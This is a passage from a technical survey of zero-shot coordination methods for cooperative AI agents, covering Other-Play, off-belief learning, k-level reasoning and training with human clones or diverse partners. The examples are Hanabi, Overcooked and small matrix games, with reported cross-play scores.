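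The improvement depended on the network's architecture. Agents with the simplest design, which had one ordinary layer before its memory layers and no connection bypassing them, cooperated almost perfectly with each other. As the networks became more complicated, agents adopted different strategies and cross-play scores fell. Every agent trained with the same 120 colour orders, so something other than the names of the colours must have caused these differences in strategy.

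### How large the improvement is

Later tests gave more mixed results. In *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI*, Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues (2022) trained 12 Other-Play agents of their own, which averaged 16.88 in cross-play and 23.1 in self-play, close to the original result. The paper also reports a much lower cross-play score, 6.258, for 13 ordinary SAD agents that Hu and colleagues had used for comparison. That score could easily be mistaken for an Other-Play result because the agents were downloaded from the Other-Play project.

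Yu and colleagues found the opposite effect when they added Other-Play to SAD and to two simpler methods, independent Q-learning (IQL) and value decomposition networks (VDN), training ten agents for each combination. Cross-play scores fell in all three cases, and also when the Other-Play agents played with agents trained by other methods. Other-Play's results were also weak in *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025), which used independent PPO (IPPO), a standard method that adjusts each agent's policy directly. Other-Play roughly doubled IPPO's cross-play score but left it below nine points.

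| Test | Learning method | Cross-play without Other-Play | Cross-play with Other-Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | SAD | 2.52 | 15.32 |
| Hu and colleagues | SAD with card prediction | 17.65 | 22.07 |
| Muglich and colleagues, *Generalized Beliefs* | SAD | 6.26 | 16.88 |
| Yu and colleagues | SAD | 14.12 | 11.35 |
| Yu and colleagues | IQL | 13.55 | 11.93 |
| Yu and colleagues | VDN | 7.70 | 6.11 |
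| Muglich and colleagues, *Expected Return Symmetries* | IPPO | 4.02 | 8.61 |

For plain SAD, scores range from about 3 to 14 without Other-Play, but only from about 11 to 17 with it. Much of the disagreement over how much Other-Play helps therefore comes from disagreement over how badly ordinary SAD agents do with each other, which depends partly on how much their networks differ.

This doesn't explain why Other-Play should do harm. Yu and colleagues found losses of 1.6 to 2.8 points in three comparisons. Each score has a standard error of about one point, so no single comparison is decisive, but all three show a loss. One possible reason is that they trained every agent for the same 500 epochs (rounds of training), while an Other-Play agent has to learn to play under 120 colour schemes and may need longer. Their table gives no self-play scores that could confirm this.

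### Codes that treat every colour alike

Other-Play removes codes that depend on particular colours, but a code in which *any* colour hint means "play your fifth card" survives because renaming the colours doesn't change it. Hu and colleagues found this code in one of their SAD agents trained with Other-Play. Their most compatible agent of the same type used colour hints mostly to tell its partner to keep a card, or to narrow down a card's identity before a rank hint settled it. When the two play together and the second agent hints a colour to protect a card, the first will tend to play its fifth card.

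Hu and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and their results suggest a partial remedy. Adding card prediction to Other-Play raised cross-play further, perhaps because agents then have less need for such codes. But card prediction is an extra task designed specifically for Hanabi, so the general argument about relabelling does not explain the whole result.

Another possible explanation for the remaining failures is that the agents do not fully learn to treat colours alike. Random permutations encourage a network to do so but cannot guarantee it. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, built the guarantee into the network. Their *symmetrizer* shows the network the same position under several relabellings, translates each answer back into the original names and averages the answers:

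$$S(\psi)(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} K_g^{-1}\,\psi(L_g x).$$

Here $\psi$ is the network, $x$ is what the agent has observed, $L_g$ relabels the input, $K_g^{-1}$ undoes the relabelling in the output, and $G$ is the chosen set of relabellings. The result is *equivariant*, meaning that swapping colours in the input swaps the same colours in the chosen move.

Muglich and colleagues used the same set of only ten colour orders in training and in the symmetrizer. Their agents scored 16.08 in cross-play, compared with 15.32 for Hu and colleagues' Other-Play agents. The symmetrized agents lost all their lives in 19.7% of games and the Other-Play agents in 30.8%. A team that runs out of lives scores zero in this test, so teams must have averaged about 20 points in the games they survived with the symmetrizer and 22 without it. The symmetrized agents apparently played more safely but scored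 somewhat less in the games they survived.

*Expected Return Symmetries* reports less encouraging results. Muglich and colleagues took trained IPPO agents and applied a symmetrizer, which averages a network's outputs over all 120 colour orders. The median cross-play score rose from 0.12 to 0.14. For agents already trained with Other-Play, it rose from 8.14 to 8.70. The gains may be small because averaging the outputs of a network that wasn't trained for it makes its play worse. Still, if unequal treatment of the colours had been the main obstacle to cross-play between Other-Play agents, removing it completely should have helped more.

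### When several policies are best

In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues stated the problem precisely and thereby found a gap in Hu and colleagues' argument that Other-Play is the best possible rule. In their *label-free coordination game*, each designer receives a copy of the same game with randomly changed names and trains a team on it. An umpire then takes one agent from each team, translates its policy back to the original names and has the agents play together. A learning rule is optimal if it gives the highest average score when all the designers use it.

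Other-Play is not always optimal in this sense, because several policies can tie for the best Other-Play score and be incompatible with each other. Treutlein and colleagues show this with a two-round game in which two players each choose one of two levers. In each round, they gain a point if they choose the same lever and lose a point if they don't. After the first round, each player sees what the other chose.

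Nothing distinguishes the levers at first, so both players choose at random. If they match, they can use that match to coordinate their next choice, either by both repeating the lever that worked or by both switching to the other one. If they don't match, they choose at random again.

A pair of repeaters averages 0.5 points. Half the time they match in both rounds, for 2 points, and half the time they lose a point in the first round and break even on average in the second. A pair of switchers also averages 0.5. But when a repeater meets a switcher, every successful first round leads to a failed second round, and the average is −0.5. Other-Play cannot choose between the two policies, because swapping the levers' names leaves both unchanged. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiments, separate training runs learned the two policies about equally often.

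Hanabi may contain similar ties. Hu and colleagues' Other-Play agents scored more than eight points lower in cross-play than in self-play, and Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the method itself, rather than imperfect training, may be responsible. They did not test this in Hanabi, but the "play your fifth card" code would fit their explanation if it scores as well as the alternatives.

Treutlein and colleagues propose *tie-breaking* as a repair. Each designer trains several policies with Other-Play and submits the one that ranks highest on a shared scale. For this scale, they used a neural network with fixed random weights, which assigns a number to every possible course of the game, and ranked each policy by its average number. Before applying the network, they replaced the names of levers with numbers in order of appearance, so that "left, left" and "right, right" look the same but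 "left, right" looks different. When each designer chose among up to 32 policies, cross-play came close to the theoretical maximum. They also prove that Other-Play with a suitable tie-breaker is optimal in the label-free game.

Treutlein and colleagues do not consider this a satisfactory solution to zero-shot coordination, because designers who can agree on a random network have agreed on an arbitrary convention, which the problem was meant to exclude. A natural preference for simple policies might justify pulling a successful lever again, but some games have no sensible tie-breaker. In one of their examples, only one player has an extra task in the final round, which makes the players distinguishable. The best policies under Other-Play then have one particular player change levers after a failed first round while the other keeps the same lever. Which player should change is arbitrary, and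 Treutlein and colleagues would prefer that both choose at random. No optimal rule for the label-free game produces that policy, because it scores lower.

They conclude that the label-free game is the wrong formalization and propose letting designers share general ideas but no code, parameters or random seeds. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

Treating more choices as arbitrary would not solve the problem either. In 1988, the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a general theory for selecting among equilibria. When Treutlein and colleagues translate the two-round game into that theory's terms, the levers can be renamed separately in each round. The players then cannot identify the lever that worked in the first round, so they must choose at random both times. With ten levers, this rules out the obvious solution of repeating a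 lever that matched. Under Other-Play, repeating is the only best policy after a match, because the players cannot agree on which of the other nine levers to switch to.

### Learning the relabellings

Other-Play also needs someone to supply the relabellings. In *Generalized Beliefs*, Muglich and colleagues criticise this requirement because it demands knowledge of the particular game. Supplying the relabellings is easy for Hanabi's colours, but Treutlein and colleagues note that finding all the relabellings of a game is, in general, as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure, a problem for which nobody knows a fast general method.

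Hu and colleagues left the discovery of relabellings to future work. *Expected Return Symmetries*, by Muglich and colleagues, takes up this problem but requires less than an exact relabelling. Its *expected return symmetries* are ways of renaming actions and observations that turn every policy with the best self-play score into another such policy, even if the renaming changes the rules. Suppose two players can match on either of two actions, and one match earns a point at once while the other earns it a step later. Swapping the actions is not an exact relabelling, because it changes when the reward arrives. But the total is the same, and a stranger has no reason to expect one match over the other.

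The definition covers only policies that try every action with some probability and choose better actions more often. Without this restriction, a renaming could scramble an agent's behaviour in positions that good play never reaches, and its self-play score would stay the same. A new partner might well lead the agent into such positions.

In Hanabi, each designer's learning procedure works as follows:

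1. It trains six policies by ordinary self-play and freezes them.
2. It picks a random swap of two actions, and trains a small network to rename the observations so that the frozen policies still score well when they act through the swap.
3. It repeats this for 64 swaps and keeps the 11 renamings that best preserve the score.
4. It trains new policies with Other-Play, using those 11 renamings in place of the 120 colour orders.

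Five agents produced independently in this way averaged 21.64 in cross-play, compared with 8.61 for Other-Play with reordered colours, probably because the learned renamings cover more kinds of difference. For example, they can exchange a colour hint for a rank hint, which no reordering of colours can do. Training therefore penalizes some codes that treat all colours alike.

The method did less well in a version of Overcooked where the cooks have different information. The cross-play score rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162.33 to 27.81, so the gap narrowed mainly because the agents became much worse at self-play. Muglich and colleagues also say that their results depend heavily on the policies used to learn the renamings. This method, too, fails in the two-lever game, because no renaming turns a repeater into a switcher.

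### Compatibility without any relabellings

Forkel and colleagues question whether training needs relabellings at all. Many learning methods add a bonus for *entropy*, which is high when a policy spreads its probability evenly over the possible moves:

$$\mathrm{Ent}(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a).$$

A coefficient $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Forkel and colleagues prove that in any Dec-POMDP, once $\alpha$ is large enough, training leads to the same policy from every random start. That policy must treat interchangeable actions alike, because otherwise training could also end at its relabelled version, which would be a different policy. After training, the agents always take their most probable action.

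The proof assumes that the policy is a complete table of probabilities and that training follows the exact direction of improvement in infinitely small steps. Forkel and colleagues claimed the same result for training with noisy estimates but withdrew the claim after finding an error, and it remains a conjecture.

The experiments still used ordinary neural networks. In two-player Hanabi, four IPPO agents with $\alpha = 0.01$ averaged 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.05 barely changed the self-play score, at 24.48, but increased the cross-play score to 24.45. In the three-player game, the same change increased cross-play from 3.57 to 24.28. These scores are far above any that Other-Play has achieved, and the method needs no list of symmetries, auxiliary task or tie-breaker. However, the agents in each group shared a network design, which made the test easier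 in that respect than the one Hu and colleagues used. Networks without memory needed a much larger bonus to become compatible.

The approach fails when good cooperation requires a reliable partner. In one of Forkel and colleagues' examples, the first player sees whether a hidden animal is a cat or a dog, and the second player has to guess. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, but either player can end the game early to earn 1 point. The first player can send one of two meaningless signals, or give up 8 points to show the partner the animal. Other-Play's objective favours showing it, which earns 10 − 8 = 2 points, the most a pair can get without a private code. With a small entropy bonus, the agents develop a private code for the signals. With a bonus large enough to prevent that, the second player guesses too erratically to justify giving up 8 points, so the first player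 ends the game for 1 point. In Yokai, another cooperative game, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents barely learned to play.

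## Off-belief learning: controlling what agents infer from each other

Other-Play does not prevent some private codes, such as using any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". *Off-Belief Learning*, by Hu and colleagues, targets the inference that makes such codes possible. In self-play, agents learn to interpret each other's moves while the policy behind those moves is still changing. In off-belief learning (OBL), agents instead interpret past moves as if they came from a policy fixed in advance.

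### The rule

Training starts from a policy $\pi_0$ that all the designers know, usually one that picks every legal move with equal probability. It then searches for a policy $\pi_1$ that plays as well as possible, assuming that every past move came from $\pi_0$ and every future move will come from $\pi_1$. The assumption about past moves is deliberately false, since the agents will play $\pi_1$ throughout.

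In the earlier example with invented numbers, a green hint raised from 30% to 87% the receiver's estimate of the chance that its second card was playable. An OBL receiver still learns which cards are green, but it assumes that the sender chose at random, so its estimate stays at 30%.

Let $\tau^i$ be everything that player $i$ has seen and done, and $\tau$ a possible full course of the game, hidden cards included. $\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau \mid \tau^i)$ is the probability of $\tau$ given $\tau^i$ if everyone has followed $\pi_0$, and $V^{\pi_1}(\tau)$ is the average reward still to come if everyone follows $\pi_1$ from there. The *counterfactual value* of the player's situation is

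$$V^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(\tau^i) = \sum_\tau \mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau \mid \tau^i)\, V^{\pi_1}(\tau).$$

The value $Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid \tau^i)$ of a single action $a$ has the same form, with $a$ as the next move and $\pi_1$ after it. The new policy favours actions with higher values:

$$\pi_1(a \mid \tau^i) = \frac{\exp\left(Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid \tau^i)/T\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a' \mid \tau^i)/T\right)}.$$

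The *temperature* $T$ controls how strongly the agent favors better actions. At a low temperature, the agent nearly always takes the best action, and if several actions tie for best, it chooses among them with equal probability.

The partner follows the same rule, so it will also treat the agent's next move as random. A hint can therefore convey only the information that the game's rules reveal. Hints can still be well worth giving because the agent expects its partner to use that information well.

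### The Cat and Dog game

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a small game, which Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, use with the same payoffs. A wall separates two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees an animal, equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and has four options:

- end the game at once for 1 point;
- remove the wall, which costs 5 points and lets Bob see the animal;
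- turn on a light on Bob's side, for free;
- leave the light off, also for free.

Unless Alice has ended the game, Bob either bails out for 0.5 or guesses the animal, for +10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. The players share all rewards.

Self-play finds a light code and earns 10. But "on" can mean cat or dog, and nothing in the game favours either. If two designers' agents settle on their codes independently and Bob always guesses, they earn 10 half the time and −10 half the time, for an average of 0. They would do better if Alice ended the game immediately. If she removes the wall, they earn 10 − 5 = 5 with no code at all. (Forkel and colleagues' cat-and-dog example is a variant in which showing the animal costs 8.)

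OBL arrives at the 5 points by working backwards from Bob's turn:

1. If Alice has removed the wall, Bob sees the animal and guesses correctly, for 10 points.
2. If the light is on, Bob assumes that Alice chose at random, so a cat and a dog are still equally likely. Guessing is worth $\tfrac12 \cdot 10 - \tfrac12 \cdot 10 = 0$, and he bails out for 0.5. The same goes if the light is off.
3. Alice can predict all this. Either setting of the light is worth 0.5 to her, ending the game is worth 1, and removing the wall is worth −5 + 10 = 5. She removes the wall.

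Hu and colleagues trained ten agents with each method. The self-play agents scored +10 in about half their cross-play pairings and −10 in the others. The first-level OBL agents scored 5 with every partner.

### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem is that for any $\pi_0$ and any positive temperature, there is exactly one $\pi_1$. The proof generalizes the argument about Alice and Bob. On the last turn of the game, the value of each action depends only on the rules and the belief $\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}$, both of which are fixed, so $\pi_1$ is uniquely determined there. It is then uniquely determined on the turn before, and so on back to the start. This argument doesn't work for self-play, because the right belief on the last turn depends on how the players behaved earlier, and their earlier behaviour depends on how the partner will respond on the last turn.

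According to the second theorem, $\pi_1$ scores at least as well as $\pi_0$ in self-play, apart from a loss due to the temperature. For a game of at most $t_{\max}$ turns, the published bound is

$$J(\pi_1) \ge J(\pi_0) - t_{\max}\,T/e.$$

The constant in the $T/e$ bound on the loss is wrong for games with more than two actions. In a single turn with temperature $T = 1$ and three actions worth 0, −1.46 and −1.46, the formula for $\pi_1$ gives an average of −0.46. A $\pi_0$ that always picks the best action gets 0, so the loss is 0.46, which exceeds $1/e \approx 0.37$. Replacing $T/e$ with $T \log n$, where $n$ is the number of actions, gives a correct bound. The loss still vanishes as the temperature falls to zero, as the rest of the theory requires.

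A third theorem covers repetition, in which $\pi_1$ becomes the new $\pi_0$. If this process settles on a policy that reproduces itself, no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating from it at any point in the game, and that small amount is again due to the temperature. This is not guaranteed after only one round.

The fourth theorem concerns grounded play. If $\pi_0$ ignores private information, its probabilities cancel in Bayes' rule, leaving a belief based only on what the rules reveal. As $T$ approaches zero, $\pi_1$ becomes the best possible policy for players who draw no inferences from each other's choices. The cancellation is not quite exact in Hanabi because a player can't hint a colour that the partner doesn't hold, so the number of legal hints, and therefore the probability of each, depends on cards the partner can't see. *The Convention Gap* (2026) therefore describes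 random moves as carrying "almost no information" beyond their literal content.

All this assumes that players take turns. If two players move at once and score 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, there are no earlier moves to reinterpret, and OBL is the same as self-play. Hu and colleagues propose letting one player move first and hiding the move from the other. This makes the policy unique again, but it can be a poor one. In the lever game, the second player would assume that the first had picked one of the ten levers at random. Each ordinary lever is then worth 0.1 and the odd one 0.09, so at a low temperature the second player picks at random among the nine ordinary levers. The first player foresees this and does the same. They score 1/9 on average, or about 0.11, with any partner trained the same way, while Other-Play's agents score 0.9.

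### Fully grounded play in Hanabi

Nobody can calculate the exact beliefs for full Hanabi, and a random team loses its lives long before it reaches most of the positions that matter. Hu and colleagues therefore train two networks. The first learns from games played by $\pi_0$ to predict a player's hidden hand, card by card from the oldest to the newest. The second learns to play. On each turn, the software draws an imaginary hand from the first network's predictions, simulates the chosen move and the partner's reply with that hand, and uses the result to judge the move. The real game continues with the real cards.

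Hu and colleagues point out that the simpler design of giving ordinary learning agents the grounded beliefs as an extra input would fail, because the agents would still develop conventions and the beliefs would stop being accurate.

The first-level agents averaged 20.92 points in self-play. Bard and colleagues had shown by counting hints that grounded information alone is not enough for perfect play, and this score roughly indicates how well agents can play with it. Ordinary self-play with the same training software averaged 24.27, so playing without inferences lowered the average score by about 3.3 points.

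The agents' play also looks grounded. They knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. For roughly another 28%, they knew only the rank, but inspection showed that these cards were safe to play whatever their colour. They sometimes played a card they knew nothing about. Because they hinted so much, they often ran short of hint tokens, and late in the game they risked a spare life or two on unknown cards, stopping when they had one life left.

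### Adding conventions one level at a time

Repeating the procedure with $\pi_1$ in place of the random policy gives a second level, whose agents interpret past moves as if a first-level agent had made them. For example, if a partner passes up a move that looked good, a second-level agent infers that the partner can see something wrong with it. Linguists use a similar model of conversation, Rational Speech Acts, which starts with a listener who takes every statement literally and adds speakers and listeners who reason about each other. In many games, people also seem to reason only a few steps deep, and less deeply when they expect an inexperienced partner.

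Conventions that appear this way can be traced to their origins. A first-level agent that wants its partner to play a card sometimes names the colour first and sometimes the rank, depending on which is more likely to leave the partner with a card it can safely play. The order of the hints therefore carries information about the cards, although the first-level partner ignores it. The second-level belief network learns this pattern when it trains on these games, so second-level agents can act on it. Later levels reinforce such patterns and add subtler ones. Fukushima and Puphal use this sequence of levels to locate conventions in the play of people and agents.

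Hu and colleagues trained four levels, with five runs of each. They tested the resulting agents with new Other-Play agents, which also learned to predict their own cards, and with "Clone Bot", a policy trained by behavioural cloning on 240,954 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena. A team that lost all its lives scored zero.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
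| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| OBL, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| OBL, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| OBL, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| OBL, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The SAD agents are the 12 from the Other-Play experiments, which vary in network design, so their cross-play score is not strictly comparable with the others. By level 4, OBL has regained nearly all of the score lost through grounded play, and its agents score almost as well with partners from other runs as they do in self-play.

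Surprisingly, first-level OBL agents score five points more with Clone Bot than Other-Play agents do, despite having a lower cross-play score. An agent's cross-play score evidently doesn't determine how well it will play with a human-like partner. Other-Play agents mostly signal playable cards by rank, whereas Clone Bot and the higher-level OBL agents use both colour and rank.

Most of the improvement with Clone Bot comes at level 2. In the three-player game, the score with clones peaks at 14.09 at that level and falls to 13.88 by level 4, though the differences are within the margin of error. Further levels can also make an agent less compatible with some partners. With "Color Bot", which Hu and colleagues trained to favour colour hints, their agents' score rose from 13.21 at level 1 to 21.78 at level 4. With "Rank Bot", an Other-Play agent that favours rank hints, it peaked at 15.99 at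 level 2 and then fell to 14.46. Each added level commits the agent more firmly to particular conventions, which helps only if its partner uses similar ones.

Two copies of Clone Bot average 21.01 points together, about four more than Clone Bot scores with even the best OBL agents. Hu and colleagues thought OBL would probably also beat Other-Play with real people, but they didn't test this. Clone Bot is a rough substitute for a person, and Dizdarević and colleagues later built proxies with further training, partly to provide a better substitute.

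### K-level reasoning

OBL resembles an older idea from behavioural game theory. In *k-level reasoning*, level 0 plays at random, and each higher level is a best response to the level directly below it. In a *cognitive hierarchy*, each level responds to a mixture of all the levels below it. Both start from a policy whose moves mean nothing, so one might expect them, like OBL, to prevent arbitrary codes.

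A first-level OBL agent assumes that its partner has played at random but will now play well, whereas a first-level agent in either hierarchy assumes that its partner will go on playing at random. In Cat and Dog, a random Bob earns an average of $(10 - 10 + 0.5)/3 \approx 0.17$ whatever he sees. Removing the wall would therefore leave Alice with about −4.8 points, so she ends the game for 1 point instead. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the cognitive hierarchy agents also ended the game at level 1. At higher levels they adopted arbitrary light codes and never found the 5-point solution.

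While developing Other-Play, Hu and colleagues had tried both hierarchies in Hanabi without success. They trained ten levels of k-level agents, with three runs each, and the cross-play score never exceeded 6.87. Levels 5, 7 and 9 scored between 6 and 7, but levels 6, 8 and 10 scored only about 2. The cognitive hierarchy was so slow to train that they stopped after five levels, none of which reached 2.5 points in cross-play.

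Cui, Hu and colleagues (2021) got the method to work in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. They first trained five levels with the usual procedure, in which each level trains for 24 hours and then stays frozen while the next one learns. This gave a cross-play score of 17.17, far above the earlier attempt, which suggests that much of the original failure was due to the training software and settings. When they then trained all five levels at the same time for 24 hours, with each level responding to the current version of the level below, the cross-play score rose to 22.14.

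Agents trained one level at a time play much worse with partners from other runs than with their own. When a level-5 agent trained this way plays with a level-4 agent, the pair scores 22.77 if both come from the same run, but 17.04 if they come from different runs. After simultaneous training, the scores are 23.47 and 23.16. An agent that trains for a whole day against a frozen partner can learn to exploit that partner's quirks, and the next level then builds on them. The agents trained one level at a time lost all their lives in 0.4% of games with their own partner and about 20% of games with partners from other runs, although the 20% varied enormously between runs. In over 90% of those losses, the agent expected a positive result from the play that lost the last life, when discarding or hinting would have been safe.

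A partner that is still learning is harder to exploit. Its early versions play almost at random, so its moves over the whole of training reveal less about its cards than the final version's moves do. Cui and colleagues checked this by training networks to infer hidden cards from a level-1 agent's play. The prediction error was 1.58 when the games came only from the final version and 1.70 when they came from versions saved throughout training. Simultaneous training therefore pushes agents towards grounded information, much as OBL does by design, but unlike OBL it has no proof that separate runs will reach the same policy.

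Cui and colleagues improved the result by training one more agent alongside the others, as a best response to all the levels, with most of the weight on the top two. It scored 23.29 in cross-play, close to OBL's 23.76, and unlike OBL it needs no simulator to play out imaginary hands. They also report a record score with a clone of human play, 16.59 compared with 16.00 for OBL, but the record is doubtful because OBL scored 16.76 in its own experiments. The two projects trained their clones on different numbers of games, which may explain why OBL's scores differ.

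### Whether separate programs find the same policy

In theory, every designer who uses OBL gets the same policy, but its networks only approximate the beliefs and values in the theorem, and the errors accumulate from level to level. In Hanabi, the gap between self-play and cross-play is small but grows from 0.07 points at level 1 to 0.17, 0.25 and 0.34 at levels 2, 3 and 4.

In Cat and Dog, higher levels diverged between runs. Hu and colleagues attribute this to noise in rarely visited situations, and with these payoffs a little noise is enough. In theory, the light tells a second-level Bob nothing about the animal, but he has few examples to learn this from because a first-level Alice almost never uses it. Bob prefers guessing to bailing out when he thinks one animal is more than 52.5% likely, because $10p - 10(1-p) > 0.5$ when $p > 0.525$. If the few examples happen to include slightly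 more cats than dogs with the light on, he will guess "cat", and Alice can then earn 10 instead of 5 by turning on the light when she sees a cat. In another run, the examples may happen to include more dogs. Hu and colleagues suggest a higher temperature or stronger regularization as a remedy.

The Hanabi runs also shared one program and one network design and differed only in their random seed, whereas two firms would write their own programs. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters for Other-Play, though not for OBL. They wrote 22 versions of Other-Play for the card game Yokai, varying details such as the type of network, the number of layers, the initial weights and the learning-rate schedule, and trained each version eight times. They discarded 11 versions whose self-play scores were too low. Among the rest, agents averaged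 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, a difference well within the margin of error.

This supports the usual practice of varying only the random start, at least for competent versions of one method in one game. It fits poorly with the original Other-Play experiments in Hanabi, where cross-play fell as the networks became more complicated. Wolski and colleagues describe the same test for OBL as an open question, and OBL involves more choices on which designers could differ. The theorem guarantees them the same policy only if they share the starting policy and the temperature. They would also have to agree on how many levels to train, and each would need an accurate belief network.

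### What off-belief learning leaves out of human play

Hu and colleagues name two features of human coordination that their method doesn't capture. When people discard in Hanabi, they try to be as predictable as possible, so that a partner who is unsure what they know can still tell which card they will discard. People also adapt to each other and invent conventions during a game.

The second omission follows directly from the rule. Hayler and colleagues observe that an agent that treats its partner's past moves as random will throw away any convention the two have just formed. In Treutlein and colleagues' two-round lever game, for example, two people who happened to choose the same lever in the first round could choose it again. OBL agents would ignore the match and choose at random again.

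## Training with cloned people or with a varied population

Other-Play and off-belief learning change the agents' learning rule, and neither uses records of human play. A designer can instead keep an ordinary learning method and change the partners that the agent trains with. Some researchers think these partners must resemble people, because only human play can show which of the possible conventions people use. Others think that training with a varied enough set of artificial partners will make an agent flexible enough to cope with people it has never met.

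### Training with a clone

Carroll and colleagues built their version of Overcooked to test the case for training with human data. They argue that a partner's mistakes do more damage in cooperative games than an opponent's mistakes do in competitive ones. In their cooperative example, one option is worth 8 if the partner responds well and 1 if they err. An agent trained by self-play chooses it because its training partner doesn't err. In the matching competitive game, an agent that expects 3 gets 7 when its opponent errs.

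They used five small kitchens:

- *Cramped Room*, where the cooks easily block each other;
- *Asymmetric Advantages*, where one cook is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver soup;
- *Coordination Ring*, a narrow loop where the cooks collide unless they go round in the same direction;
- *Forced Coordination*, where neither cook can serve a soup alone;
- *Counter Circuit*, where passing onions across a counter is quicker than carrying them around it.

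After removing incomplete and very poor games, Carroll and colleagues had 12 to 17 games played by pairs of people for each kitchen. They split these games into two halves and trained a clone on each half. One clone became a training partner, and the other served as the human proxy in tests.

They then trained an agent as a best response to the first clone. An agent that trained only with a competent clone often let the clone do all the work, so in every kitchen except Forced Coordination they started with self-play and gradually switched to the clone. They compared the result with ordinary self-play and with *population-based training*, in which three agents learned by playing with each other and a modified copy regularly replaced the weakest.

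The self-play and population-trained agents did very well with their own partners, but with the human proxy they struggled to match even a plain clone. The agent trained with a clone did much better with the proxy, though not as well as an agent trained with the proxy itself.

Carroll and colleagues also recruited 60 people online, assigned each to one type of agent and had them play in all five kitchens. The clone-trained agent scored highest in three kitchens and roughly equalled the better of the other two agents in the other two kitchens. Across all five, its advantage was statistically significant over the agents trained by self-play (p = 0.01) and population-based training (p < 0.01). In some kitchens, people paired with this agent scored more than pairs of people did.

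The advantage over self-play was smaller with people than with the proxy, perhaps because people can adapt to an inflexible partner. In Cramped Room, for example, self-play agents kept to one route to the serving counter, and people learned to stay out of the way. The result also depends somewhat on which games are included. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games, including many in which participants seemed to be testing or obstructing the agent instead of cooking. When they put the uncooperative games back, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

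It isn't clear that the agent benefited from the clone's resemblance to people. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents used only the top pot and waited beside it while their human partner filled the bottom one. The clone-trained agent used both. It may have learned this because people use both pots, or because a clone behaves more randomly than a self-play partner and so exposes the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues considered the second explanation unlikely, partly because population-based training should also make agents more robust, yet agents trained that way had the same problems. But the population had only three agents, all with the same network design, so it wasn't very varied.

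In Hanabi, randomness alone does help. Yu and colleagues trained agents by self-play for 400 epochs, then for another 100 with a fifth of the partner's moves replaced by random ones. This raised the cross-play score from 13.55 to 15.72 for IQL and from 7.70 to 11.38 for VDN. SAD gained only half a point, which is within the margin of error, but its score with agents trained by other methods rose from 11.32 to 13.19. None of these partners were human or imitated humans.

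### Learning a group's convention from a few moves

A best response to a clone can be only as good as the clone. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, use far less data. They assume that the agent will join a group with a settled convention, and that self-play could find this convention but might find another one. A few observed moves can then be enough to steer training, even if they are far too few to show how to play. Each agent maximizes

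$$J_i(\pi) + \lambda \sum_{(s,a) \in \mathcal{D}_i} \log \pi_i(a \mid s),$$

where $J_i$ is its average reward, $\mathcal{D}_i$ is the set of observed moves $a$ in situations $s$ for that player's role, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of imitation.

In their traffic game, ten agents drove around a grid, earning a point for each destination they reached and losing five for hitting another agent. In 20 runs of self-play, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Adding 20 observed moves from a new group, two per driver, guided training to that group's convention. A policy trained only to imitate those moves could not drive.

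A language game gave a similar result. A speaker knew which of three landmarks was the target and could send one of 20 symbols to a listener, which had to move to the target. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to assign a different symbol to each landmark. Imitation alone was enough for the speaker, which had to learn only three symbols, but it failed badly for the listener, which also had to learn to navigate.

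Observations can even lead to a convention that self-play almost never finds. In a version of the Stag Hunt, an agent earns one point for each plant it collects, while two agents who step onto a stag together earn five points each. Early in training, a partner rarely arrives at the right moment, so agents learn to collect plants. No pair trained by ordinary self-play learned to hunt. When training included a moderate number of moves from agents that did hunt, it often produced a hunter.

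Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that observations help in games where an agent has more reason to follow a convention the more closely its partner follows it. The proof covers a simpler procedure, in which the data determine only the starting policies and two players then take turns switching to a best response. If imitation continues throughout training, it can create conventions that the real game doesn't have. Suppose five players each choose A or B and earn a point for every other player who makes the same choice. If imitation forces one player to choose A, the other four can settle on B, an outcome that would not be stable if everyone were free to switch. Lerer and Peysakhovich saw no sign of this problem in their experiments.

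Their test partners were all trained agents that had settled on a convention. Carroll and colleagues object that people make mistakes and may not have settled on any equilibrium, so they use human data only to build the training partner. The method they criticize also works only if self-play can correctly fill in most of the convention from a few examples. This is easy when the choice is between left and right, but two Hanabi agents can agree on what one hint means and disagree on many others.

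### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, make the case for variety. Their method, *Fictitious Co-Play*, has three steps:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, from different random starts.
2. Save three frozen copies of each: one untrained, one from when it earned about half its final score, and one fully trained.
3. Train a new agent as a best response to all 96 copies.

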